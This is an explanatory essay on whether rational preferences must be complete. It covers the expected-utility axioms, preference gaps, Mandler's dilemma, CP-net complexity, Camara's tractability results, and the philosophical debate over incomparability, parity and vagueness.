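# Must rational preferences be complete? Gaps in preference, coherent extendibility, and testing learned systems

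## What does it mean for preferences to be complete?

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or holds the two equally good. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, though in most of the literature it is a person, and its preferences are its comparisons of one option with another. Normative decision theory studies what conditions an agent's attitudes must meet for the agent to be rational, whatever it wants. Completeness is the simplest of the conditions that concern preferences. Since shortly after the Second World War, economic theorists have treated it as one of two basic marks of rational preference, along with transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. Critics have objected for almost as long that a person can leave some comparisons unmade without being irrational.

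### Preference, indifference and gaps

Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career in law (A) and a career in music (B). Law is secure and pays well, but she has cared about music since childhood. After months of thought, she cannot judge either career to be at least as good as the other. Then the law firm raises its offer by a thousand pounds a year. She prefers law with the raise (A⁺) to law without it, but she still cannot rank A⁺ against B.

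We can describe her position using only weak preference, where A ≽ B means "the agent judges A at least as good as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual definitions of strict preference and indifference in terms of this relation. For any two options A and B, we can ask the agent whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A, so there are four possible pairs of answers.

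| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A | A ≻ B |
| no | yes | strict preference for B | B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | indifference | A ∼ B |
| no | no | a gap | none |

An agent who is indifferent between two options has judged them equal, so any improvement to one makes her prefer it. A gap is the absence of a judgement about how the options compare. The graduate has a gap between A and B, and her response to the extra thousand pounds is a sign of it, because if she had judged the two careers exactly equal, the raise would have made her prefer law. Other writers call such options "unranked" or "incomparable". A gap need not be very wide, and ten times the salary might well make her prefer law.

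### The four axioms

An agent's preferences range over an outcome space, the set of all the outcomes that she might have to compare. Completeness is the condition that they contain no gaps:

For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).

Transitivity links comparisons with one another. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

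An agent who satisfies both axioms can rank any finite set of options in a single list from best to worst, with ties allowed. The list doesn't show how much better one option is than another. To measure that, decision theorists use lotteries, which are options that give each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Two further axioms apply to lotteries.

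Continuity is the condition that nothing is so good or so bad that probabilities cease to matter. Given a best, a middle and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one:

If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

Some people object to this because they believe they would refuse any gamble between death and ten dollars, however small the chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

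Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking:

For any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

The axiom needs the words "exactly when" because the left-to-right implication alone would allow an agent to regard any chance of a prize, however slim, as no worse than the prize for certain.

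Many sensible people violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the encyclopedia entry presents it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33. Now many people choose the $2,500 option. But within each choice, the prize on the 66 tickets is the same for both options, so by independence changing it should not affect which option people prefer.

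### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows from the four axioms together. Let there be finitely many outcomes, and let the agent have preferences over all the lotteries that one can build from them. Then her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

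EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The numbers come from the agent's own comparisons. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that she would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4 and all lotteries would be ranked the same, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In mathematical terms, the utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

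The theorem implies only that an agent who obeys the axioms compares lotteries as if she were maximising expected utility. She need not have a utility function in mind or try to maximise it.

The proof uses completeness in its first step. To construct u, we rank the outcomes from worst to best, fix the utilities of the worst and the best, and use continuity to place every other outcome between them. If there is a gap in preference among the outcomes, there is no single ranking to start from. No other proof could remove the need for completeness, because the "if" half of the theorem shows that anyone who maximises the expectation of a single utility function has complete preferences.

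That much has nothing to do with lotteries. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So if a function u is to represent an agent's preferences, in the sense that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, then for every pair of options the agent must weakly prefer at least one to the other. Try it on the graduate. If law gets the higher number, she prefers law, which is false, and if music does, she prefers music. Equal numbers make her indifferent, and then A⁺, which must have a higher number than A, comes out above B. Every assignment credits her with a judgement that she has not made. (Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function in their turn, once the options are infinitely many. An agent who cares about a second good only to break ties in the first has complete and transitive preferences over bundles of the two, and no function with real values can represent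 them.)

A set of utility functions can still represent incomplete preferences when a single function cannot. For the graduate, one function might give most weight to income and security and another to the work itself, and she would weakly prefer an option when both rank it at least as high as the alternative. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under fairly general conditions, a preference relation over lotteries has such a multi-utility representation if it satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness. But the graduate no longer has a single quantity to maximise, and when her functions disagree about two options, the representation does not rank them.

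### Preference as choice and preference as judgement

Whether preferences have gaps depends on what a preference is. Economists have often identified preference with choice, or with the disposition to choose, an approach called revealed preference theory. On this choice reading, completeness holds almost by definition, assuming only that the agent cannot avoid choosing. If the graduate must take either law or music, she "prefers" whichever she takes.

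On the judgement reading, a preference is an attitude, typically the view that one option is better or more desirable than another, and it helps explain a choice but is distinct from it. Thoma (2021) describes this view as a very common conviction among decision theorists. On this reading completeness can plainly fail, since a person may have to act before reaching a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. Someone could be made to pick, but it is much less clear that she must think one is at least as good as the other. Many philosophers go further and hold that rationality governs only the judgements an agent actually has and does not require her to form new ones.

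The economist Michael Mandler used the difference between the readings to pose a dilemma. His conclusion, given in the subtitle of *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), is that rationality implies completeness or transitivity, but not both. He returned to the theme in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), and the introduction to his recent book, *Economics without Preferences*, contains a short version of the argument.

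According to Mandler, nineteenth-century economists had a reason to believe that preferences are complete. They thought of goods as sources of pleasure, and given any two amounts of pleasure, one must be at least as large as the other. Postwar economists dropped this psychology but kept the completeness axiom, and Mandler thinks they never found another justification for it. Their usual reply to doubters was to make the agent choose and call the result her preference, but he thinks this reply fails.

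On the judgement reading, rationality supports transitivity. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up where she started, with less money. This is the simplest case of a money pump. Mandler argues that gaps do not expose anyone to this kind of harm, because an agent can accept every offer of something she strictly prefers and decline to swap between options she cannot rank. So she has a self-interested reason to keep her judgements transitive, but not to complete them.

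Suppose the graduate follows that policy and an economist infers her preferences from her choices. She keeps the better-paid law job when offered the music career, and keeps the music career when offered the better-paid law job. The economist has to record that each is at least as good as the other, so A⁺ ∼ B. She behaves the same way with the original law job, so A ∼ B. Transitivity then requires A ∼ A⁺, but she takes the extra thousand pounds whenever she chooses between those two. Her revealed preferences are therefore complete but not transitive. She isn't being foolish, because if she swapped freely between options she couldn't rank, she might go from A⁺ to B and then from B to A, and end up in the same law firm on the lower salary.

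Saying that she was indifferent all along does not remove the problem, because an indifference that covers her gaps is intransitive, for the reason just given. Mandler is relaxed about which label is used.

A defender of the choice reading can reply that the circumstances of a choice belong in the description of an option if they change what the agent is choosing. The philosopher John Broome makes a similar argument for transitivity. Staying in music would then be a different option from leaving the law for music, and the graduate's choices would be consistent. But I think few economists would want to describe options this way.

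The relation would no longer compare careers with one another, and the options would be described so finely that hardly any pattern of choice could count as a violation of transitivity.

The dilemma is narrower than the subtitle may suggest. An agent with no gaps can satisfy both axioms on both readings, and Mandler does not deny this. He argues against the belief that rationality requires both axioms, because the case for completeness relies on one notion of preference and the case for transitivity relies on the other. His argument is strong, though philosophers who work on sequences of choices dispute its weakest premise, that gaps do no harm.

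### Aumann's doubt

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wondered whether a person can always decide between two alternatives, as completeness requires. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the mathematician and economist Robert Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to theirs that does not assume completeness. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory.

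Aumann had two complaints about completeness. It is inaccurate as a description of real life, though so are some of the other axioms, as Allais's tickets illustrate for independence. He also thought that completeness, unlike the other axioms, is hard to accept even as an ideal. A person who learns that her choices violate independence may feel some pressure to revise them, but it is less obvious what the graduate has done wrong. Aumann asked whether rationality demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries, and he added that this question arises even when there are few basic alternatives, because a handful of outcomes yields infinitely many lotteries.

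In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theory's theorems was false as stated. He showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if one strengthens the assumption that plays the role of continuity. Dropping completeness can therefore require stronger versions of the other axioms.

The doubt has since spread beyond economics. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) analyzes rational decision-making with incomplete preferences, starting from the position that completeness is neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible. Its explanation of people's attachment to what they already have is broadly similar to Mandler's.

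If completeness is too demanding, a weaker requirement is still needed, because even a few judgements can be inconsistent with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and require coherent extendibility, which means that an agent's preferences may have gaps as long as they could be filled without violating any of the other conditions of rationality.

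## Why is completeness harder to satisfy when there are very many outcomes?

So far the graduate has had only two careers to compare, but completeness applies to every pair in her outcome space, which may be enormous. A large space makes completeness harder to satisfy because it may contain more pairs than anyone could consider, outcomes that differ in kind, and outcomes she has never thought of.

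### Number

With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so ten outcomes make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. The number of outcomes also grows quickly when we describe them by their features. Suppose the graduate describes jobs by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the job has a pension and whether it is in her home town. Each feature doubles the number of possible jobs, so 20 features make 1,048,576 jobs and about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Judging one pair a second without stopping, she would need more than 17,000 years. Because of this growth, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) say in *CP-nets* that it is usually infeasible to ask people directly for their preferences over all outcomes.

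Transitivity makes many of the comparisons unnecessary, because they follow from others. A standard sorting method can order 1,000 outcomes with fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and the million jobs with about 20 million. At one comparison a second, 20 million would take under eight months. But sorting works only if she has an answer for each comparison it uses, even if the answer is a tie.

As the number of features grows, a smaller share of job pairs is easy to compare. Suppose that she would rather have each feature than not, whatever the rest of the job is like, but has no view about how much any of them matters. Then one job is better than another if it has every feature of the other and at least one more. This rule ranks 19 of the 28 pairs when there are three features, but only about 0.6% of pairs when there are 20. To compare the rest, she has to weigh some features against others.

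### Variety

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness is more compelling when the options are all quite similar, such as investment portfolios. Portfolios serve the same purpose, so an investor has some idea of what would make one better than another. The encyclopedia's other example compares literacy with longer life, which share no such purpose. The difficulty of comparing options like these can arise with only two outcomes, but a large set of outcomes is more likely to contain such a pair.

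Experiments suggest that people find unlike options harder to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is easier when the difference in value between the options is large relative to the sum of their differences on each feature. In one of their examples, phone plan X costs $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte, plan Y costs $10.95 and $4.45, and plan Z costs $32 and $1.60. For a household that uses ten gigabytes a month, X is $9.95 cheaper than Y, and the differences in their fixed and data charges add up to $10.05, so the ratio is 0.99. Z is $7.45 cheaper than Y, but the differences in their charges add up to $49.55, so the ratio is only 0.15. The household has to do some arithmetic to see that Z is a better buy than Y.

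In choices between goods with several features, Shubatt and Yang found that people made errors more than four times as often on the problems with the lowest ratios as on those with the highest. People also changed their answers more than four times as often when they saw the same problem again. The researchers had fixed the value of each good in advance, so every problem had a right answer. Their results therefore show that dissimilarity makes a good's value harder to find, but not whether every good has such a value.

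Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count someone as having a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes in how the question is put. They describe an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the full clean-up. They asked another 170 people to fill in a missing figure so that the two programmes would be equally good, and inferred from the answers that only 12% favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude from this and similar studies that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition, since someone with a settled view about beaches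 and money might still express it badly when asked for a number.

### Unawareness

People cannot rank outcomes they have not conceived of. In 1950 no graduate had a preference between composing for video games and practising data-protection law, because neither occupation existed. The gap in our graduate's preferences is different, because she has thought about both of her possible careers.

A defender of completeness can restrict the outcome space to the outcomes the agent has in mind and require her to rank only those. That is reasonable, but her preferences can then become incomplete when she learns something. Adding one new outcome to n old ones creates n new pairs, and adding one new yes-or-no feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Old outcomes can also split. If she learns that some employers read their staff's private messages, a job she had thought of as a single outcome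 becomes two, and her previous ranking does not settle where either belongs.

### The reply from compact rules

The best reply to these worries is that an agent need not consider pairs one at a time, because a utility function is a short rule that ranks them all. The graduate could give each of her 20 features a weight and score a job by adding up the weights of the features it has. These 20 weights would rank more than a million jobs, and she could compare any two jobs in a minute. Boutilier and colleagues note that in some engineering design problems, people commonly assume an additive rule like this and ask the user only for the weights.

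Preferences can be complete even over infinitely many options. The traveller who assigned 1 to Cardiff, 3/4 to Bangkok and 0 to Amsterdam can rank all of the infinitely many lotteries over the three cities.

A person can prefer one outcome to another without having thought about the pair beforehand. Anyone who understands whole numbers knows that 48,213 is larger than 47,998, though she has probably never compared the two. We might say that someone prefers one job to another if her standards settle the question and she would give that answer when asked. Many of our beliefs seem to be like this, and it would be odd to hold preferences to a stricter test.

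As an answer to the problem of number, this seems to me correct.

A rule helps much less when the outcomes differ in kind, because somebody has to supply the weights. Suppose a donor wants a rule for comparing literacy with longer life. She needs to know how much one person learning to read is worth relative to another person reaching sixty, which is the comparison she could not make. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, pictured a person with complete preferences as someone who "possesses a clear intuition of preference" between any two events. The donor can pick a number, but that does not give her such an intuition.

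The rule does not help either when the graduate is unaware of a feature that matters to her. If it scores jobs on 20 features, it gives the same score to two jobs that differ only in some other feature, and so represents her as indifferent between them. If that other feature is whether the employer reads her messages, she will stop being indifferent as soon as she hears of it.

### Short descriptions that leave gaps

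A description of someone's preferences can also be short without being complete. People often state preferences conditionally and with everything else held fixed. For example, someone may prefer white wine if she is having fish. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph that records such statements. Each feature is a node, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the value of the first affects her preference among values of the second. Each node has a table that gives her preference among that feature's values for every combination of values of the features that point to it.

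One of Boutilier and colleagues' examples concerns evening dress. The jacket and trousers may each be black or white, and the shirt red or white. The wearer has three rules:

- She prefers a black jacket to a white one.
- She prefers black trousers to white ones.
- She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they do not.

Each rule compares outfits that differ in one garment. To compare outfits that differ in more than one, we look for a chain of single changes, each an improvement. For example, we can start with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, change the jacket to black, and then change the trousers to black. So the all-black suit with a red shirt is better than the all-white suit with a red shirt. The eight outfits form 28 pairs, and such chains rank 24 of them.

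| Place in the ranking | Jacket and trousers | Shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both black | red |
| 2 | both black | white |
| 3 to 6 | black jacket, white trousers | white, then red |
| 3 to 6 | white jacket, black trousers | white, then red |
| 7 | both white | red |
| 8 | both white | white |

The four remaining pairs all compare a black jacket and white trousers with a white jacket and black trousers. The wearer's rules do not settle whether jacket colour matters more than trouser colour. She may have an unstated view or none. Either way, she could add one without contradicting herself, because Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one complete ranking satisfies any CP-net whose arrows do not form a loop. They also show that, for a given set of outcomes, an order that respects the rules is easy to compute.

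Working out what the rules already imply can be much harder when there are many outcomes. With three features we can search for chains by hand, but even then a chain may change a feature and later change it back. From the all-white suit with a red shirt, the wearer can change to a black jacket, then to a white shirt, then to black trousers, and finally back to a red shirt, improving the outfit every time. With many features the chains can be very long. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), deciding whether one outcome beats another is NP-hard even for nets without loops, though some special cases are easier. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

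Some ordinary preferences contain loops, in which each choice depends on the other. A diner may prefer red wine if the meal is meat and white if it is fish, and also prefer meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that, for nets that may contain loops, deciding whether one outcome beats another is PSPACE-complete, even if every feature is yes-or-no. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

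The proof by Goldsmith and colleagues translates planning problems into questions about preference. In a planning problem, actions change facts about the world when certain conditions hold, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal. Goldsmith and colleagues first break each action into steps that change a single fact. They then turn each step into a rule that, under the same conditions, the agent prefers the new value of that fact to the old one. A plan then exists exactly when the goal is preferred to the starting state, so a fast method for comparing outcomes would also solve planning problems quickly. One of their constructions includes a counter that must run through 2ⁿ values, which for n = 20 means a chain of more than a million improvements.

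So a person's stated preferences may determine which of two outcomes she prefers even when she has no practical way of working it out. This limits agents whose values take the form of conditional rules, but it does not refute the reply from utility functions, because an agent who can calculate the utility of an outcome can compare any two by calculating the utility of each.

### What a utility function costs to use

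Comparing two options is only part of choosing, however, since the best option may be one of millions. The economist Modibo Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks what preferences an expected-utility maximiser can have if she must choose in a reasonable time. In his model, an outcome is a list of n numbers, such as the incomes from n investments, and the agent chooses among lotteries over such lists. He makes four main assumptions:

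- The agent maximises the expectation of some continuous utility function, so her preferences are complete.
- The menus she may face include every menu of two lotteries and every "product menu", on which she makes n separate choices and may combine them however she likes.
- The time she takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the menu's description.
- P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved this, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

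Product menus are hard because a short description can cover a vast number of options. If the agent makes 20 choices, each between two lotteries, the menu lists 40 lotteries, but she can combine them in 1,048,576 ways.

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric preferences, where the components are interchangeable, as a pound from one investment is with a pound from another. He proves that such an agent can choose in time only if her utility function is additively separable:

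u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

With a function of this form, the expected utility of a combination is the sum of the expected utilities of its parts. The agent can pick the better lottery in each of the 20 choices separately, so she needs only 40 calculations.

In Camara's example, someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils has to make two choices together. For each of two kinds of fruit, she chooses between a ticket that gives her one piece if a coin lands heads and a ticket that gives her one piece if the same coin lands tails. For either fruit alone, the tickets are equally good. But if she takes heads for one fruit and tails for the other, she is certain to eat, while two heads tickets leave her with nothing half the time.

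This is easy with one coin and two fruits. With more complicated lotteries, the same utility function, which counts only the largest payment, can encode a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", and the task is to find the truth values that make as many clauses true as possible. No polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. To turn the puzzle into a menu, Camara divides the possible results of a random draw into equally likely parts, one for each clause. He replaces each variable with a choice between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery, each of which pays 1 in the parts whose clauses that value would make true and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets utility 1 in a part exactly when her choices make its clause true, so her expected utility is the proportion of true clauses. If she could always find the best combination quickly, she could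 solve the puzzle quickly. Camara extends the argument to every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

Additive separability is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, it makes her utility linear in that total, so she must be risk-neutral. When preferences are not symmetric, Camara allows some interaction between components if it is sparse enough. For example, the value of petrol and snow boots may depend on where a person lives, but she can work out what she would buy in each city and then choose the city. Camara's proof for this case relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

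This result is about finding the best of many options, not about completeness, which is a condition on pairs. Camara points out in a footnote that with only three lotteries the agent can evaluate each and take the best, even if her utility function is not separable, and comparing two is no harder. But the agent cannot always find the best of a million combinations in time. She may respond by adopting a simpler utility function, in which case her preferences are complete and usable but no longer reflect what she cares about.

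An agent who must choose quickly may do better to give up maximising expected utility. Assuming a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Camara shows that, for many objectives, no fast method that maximises the expected value of some utility function can guarantee her any fixed share of the best achievable result. Other fast methods guarantee at least half of the best achievable result for these objectives. The ones he describes violate continuity or involve choosing at random, and he does not argue that they require gaps in preference.

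One objection is that these results concern the worst case. A method might find the best option within a minute on 99% of menus and a worse one on the rest. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice*, a short 2023 account of the same work, that this may be a reasonable way to choose, but it does not maximise expected utility, which requires the best option every time. He is right about the definition, but a risk-averse investor who nearly always chooses well has little reason to become risk-neutral for the sake of the remaining 1% of menus.

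### Irrational to demand, or only costly to meet?

Computational difficulty alone does not make completeness an unreasonable standard, because consistency is hard to check too. Deciding whether a long logical formula could be true is a classic hard problem, yet few people conclude that a rational person may contradict herself. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether the preferences in a CP-net are consistent, which in this setting means deciding whether some complete ranking satisfies them. If we rejected completeness because it is computationally hard, we would have to reject coherent extendibility as well.

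The effort of ranking many outcomes does matter when we criticise actual agents. Someone who has not ranked a million jobs is no more at fault than someone who has not worked out every consequence of her beliefs. But a defender of completeness can accept this and say that the axiom describes an ideal agent with unlimited time and memory. The donor's case is a better objection to that defence than the number of outcomes, because she has only two outcomes to compare and it is far from obvious that more time or memory would help her work out which is better.

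## How can a gap be told apart from indifference or ignorance?

When the donor declines to rank literacy against longer life, she may have a gap in her preferences, think the two are exactly equal, or think that one is better without knowing which. An observer would often find it hard to tell these states apart, and she might too. The usual way to rule out indifference is to improve one of the options slightly and ask again.

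### The small-improvement test

The test looks for three answers:

- She does not prefer A to B, or B to A.
- She prefers A⁺, a slightly better version of A, to A.
- She does not prefer A⁺ to B.

The graduate could not have given all three answers about law, music and the extra thousand pounds if she were indifferent between the two careers and her preferences were transitive. If she were indifferent, A⁺ ≽ A and A ≽ B would give A⁺ ≽ B. Since she does not strictly prefer A⁺ to B, B ≽ A⁺ would also hold. But then A ≽ B and B ≽ A⁺ would give A ≽ A⁺, which contradicts her preference for the raise. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, she has a gap.

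Leonard Savage's work of 1954 contains a hint of the small-improvement argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Later philosophers, among them Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit, applied the argument to value instead of preference, and Ruth Chang gave it its name.

The test would have been inconclusive if the raise had made the graduate prefer law. She might have been indifferent before, or she might have had a gap so narrow that a thousand pounds was enough to overcome it. Smaller raises would help to tell which, until they became too small for her to care about.

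Passing the test does not explain why she has no preference. Philosophers have offered four main explanations, which differ over how the careers compare.

| Explanation | How do law and music compare? | Could she find out which is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing else relates them | No, because neither is |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but they are "on a par" | No, because neither is |
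| Vagueness | One is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which | No, because the facts do not settle it |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal | Yes, at least in principle |

### Incomparability

Raz's example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The case for calling them incomparable is that if law were better than music, there would have to be a correct way of weighing security against love of the work, and nothing about either career seems to single out one such way. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) find the same reasoning in several authors they criticise, including the semanticist Hans Kamp. Kamp imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. We count both abilities as signs of cleverness and have no rule for weighing them, so Kamp thought it true neither that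 Smith is cleverer nor that Jones is.

Raz also argued that some goods depend on our refusing to compare them. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thought the indignation most people would feel comes partly from a belief that companionship and money are incomparable, and that a person without this belief is not capable of companionship. He denied that those who take the money act against reason, so he did not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum. Chang objects that this makes incomparability relative to the social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also covers few cases, because nobody's capacity for law or music depends on refusing to compare the two.

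### Parity

Chang accepts that neither career need be better and that the two need not be equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

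Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the series to Michelangelo.

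Chang's argument looks like the sorites, or puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the argument is an instance of this puzzle. The resemblance is close enough to weaken the argument considerably. Anyone who believes in incomparability can say that the items stop being comparable somewhere along the series, with no sharp boundary, just as a shrinking heap stops being a heap.

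The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. One graduate could then prefer law and another music without either being mistaken, and each could have complete preferences. If he is right, a gap in the values of two careers does not have to produce a gap in anyone's preferences.

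Dorr and colleagues object to his treatment of "at least as good". On his account, A is at least as good as B if we are required either to prefer A or to be indifferent between them. But rationality might require us to have one of these two attitudes without requiring either in particular. Then A would be at least as good as B, and B would not be at least as good as A, yet A would not be better than B.

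### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome thinks these supposed cases of incomparability are cases of vagueness. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald, because the word "bald" has no precise boundary. "Better" may be vague in the same way. If so, the graduate would be wrong to conclude that neither career is better just because neither is definitely better.

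Broome also argues that incomparability and vagueness cannot exist together. In a series of law jobs that differ only in salary, the worst-paid might be worse than the career in music and the best-paid better. If the jobs in the middle are incomparable with music, then, since "better" is vague, there should be some near the top of this middle range for which "better than music" is neither true nor false. Music is certainly not better than these jobs. Broome then applies his "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. So these jobs are better than music after all, and the range has a sharp upper edge. He concludes that we should give up incomparability, because we cannot deny that value words are vague.

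Many philosophers reject the collapsing principle, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The old bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. But the statue is definitely not heavier than the old bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that they are heavier than the statue, so by the principle they are heavier. The statue would then have to contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

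Vagueness can explain the test's results without Broome's principle. Vague words are common, so this explanation of the graduate's answers doesn't require adding incomparability or a fourth relation to our theory. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument on its own is consistent with vagueness, but she replies that an arbitrary decision resolves a case of vagueness and not a comparison like the graduate's. Deciding to call a borderline man bald leaves nothing more to settle, whereas simply deciding to call law the better career doesn't answer the question of how law and music compare.

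Dorr and colleagues doubt that the difference is real. They imagine two lists of careers, say one in law and one in music, each running from poor to excellent in small steps. We alternate between the lists as we go up, and each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. At every step we would also be inclined to deny that one of the two careers is good and the other is not. But the first career is not good and the last one is, so at least one of these denials must be false. This trouble comes from the vagueness of "good", and it feels no different from our trouble in comparing the careers. Chang could answer that two kinds of difficulty may feel the same, but much of her case rests on their feeling different.

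### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues go further and argue that no comparison we can express with "more" or "at least as" has gaps. Their principle, which they call comparability, is that if two things can be assessed for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. It doesn't apply to the height of the square root of two, because numbers can't be assessed for height. They defend comparability as part of the logic of comparatives, just as transitivity is.

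One argument against incomparability appeals to the inferences people ordinarily make. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", most people would conclude that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. People don't reason this way about relations that do have gaps. For example, nobody concludes from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

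A believer in incomparability might reply that whenever we use the word "better", we assume the two papers are comparable. But if the word carried that assumption, "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" should not sound acceptable from someone who has no idea whether the papers can be ranked, and it sounds perfectly acceptable.

Their other main argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, under which anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose that a certain law job is not a good career, but would be with another thousand pounds a year. Then no music career can be incomparable with the job both with and without the raise. If the music career is good, it is better than the job without the raise, and if it is not good, the job with the raise is better than it. The same reasoning rules out any career being incomparable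 with jobs on both sides of the line between good and not good. Yet weighing salary against love of the work is no easier at that line than anywhere else. The argument also applies to "very good" and "among the best", so a believer in incomparability would have to accept many such lines and explain why gaps never cross them.

Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend the possibility of incomparable values against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist the principle is to call a career good if it is better than an average one. Suppose careers are scored for pay and enjoyment, with the average career at (0, 0), and one career is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. A law job at (1, 1) is good. A music career at (−1, 3) is not, because it is incomparable with the average career. But the law job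 is not better than the music career, so Strong Monotonicity fails.

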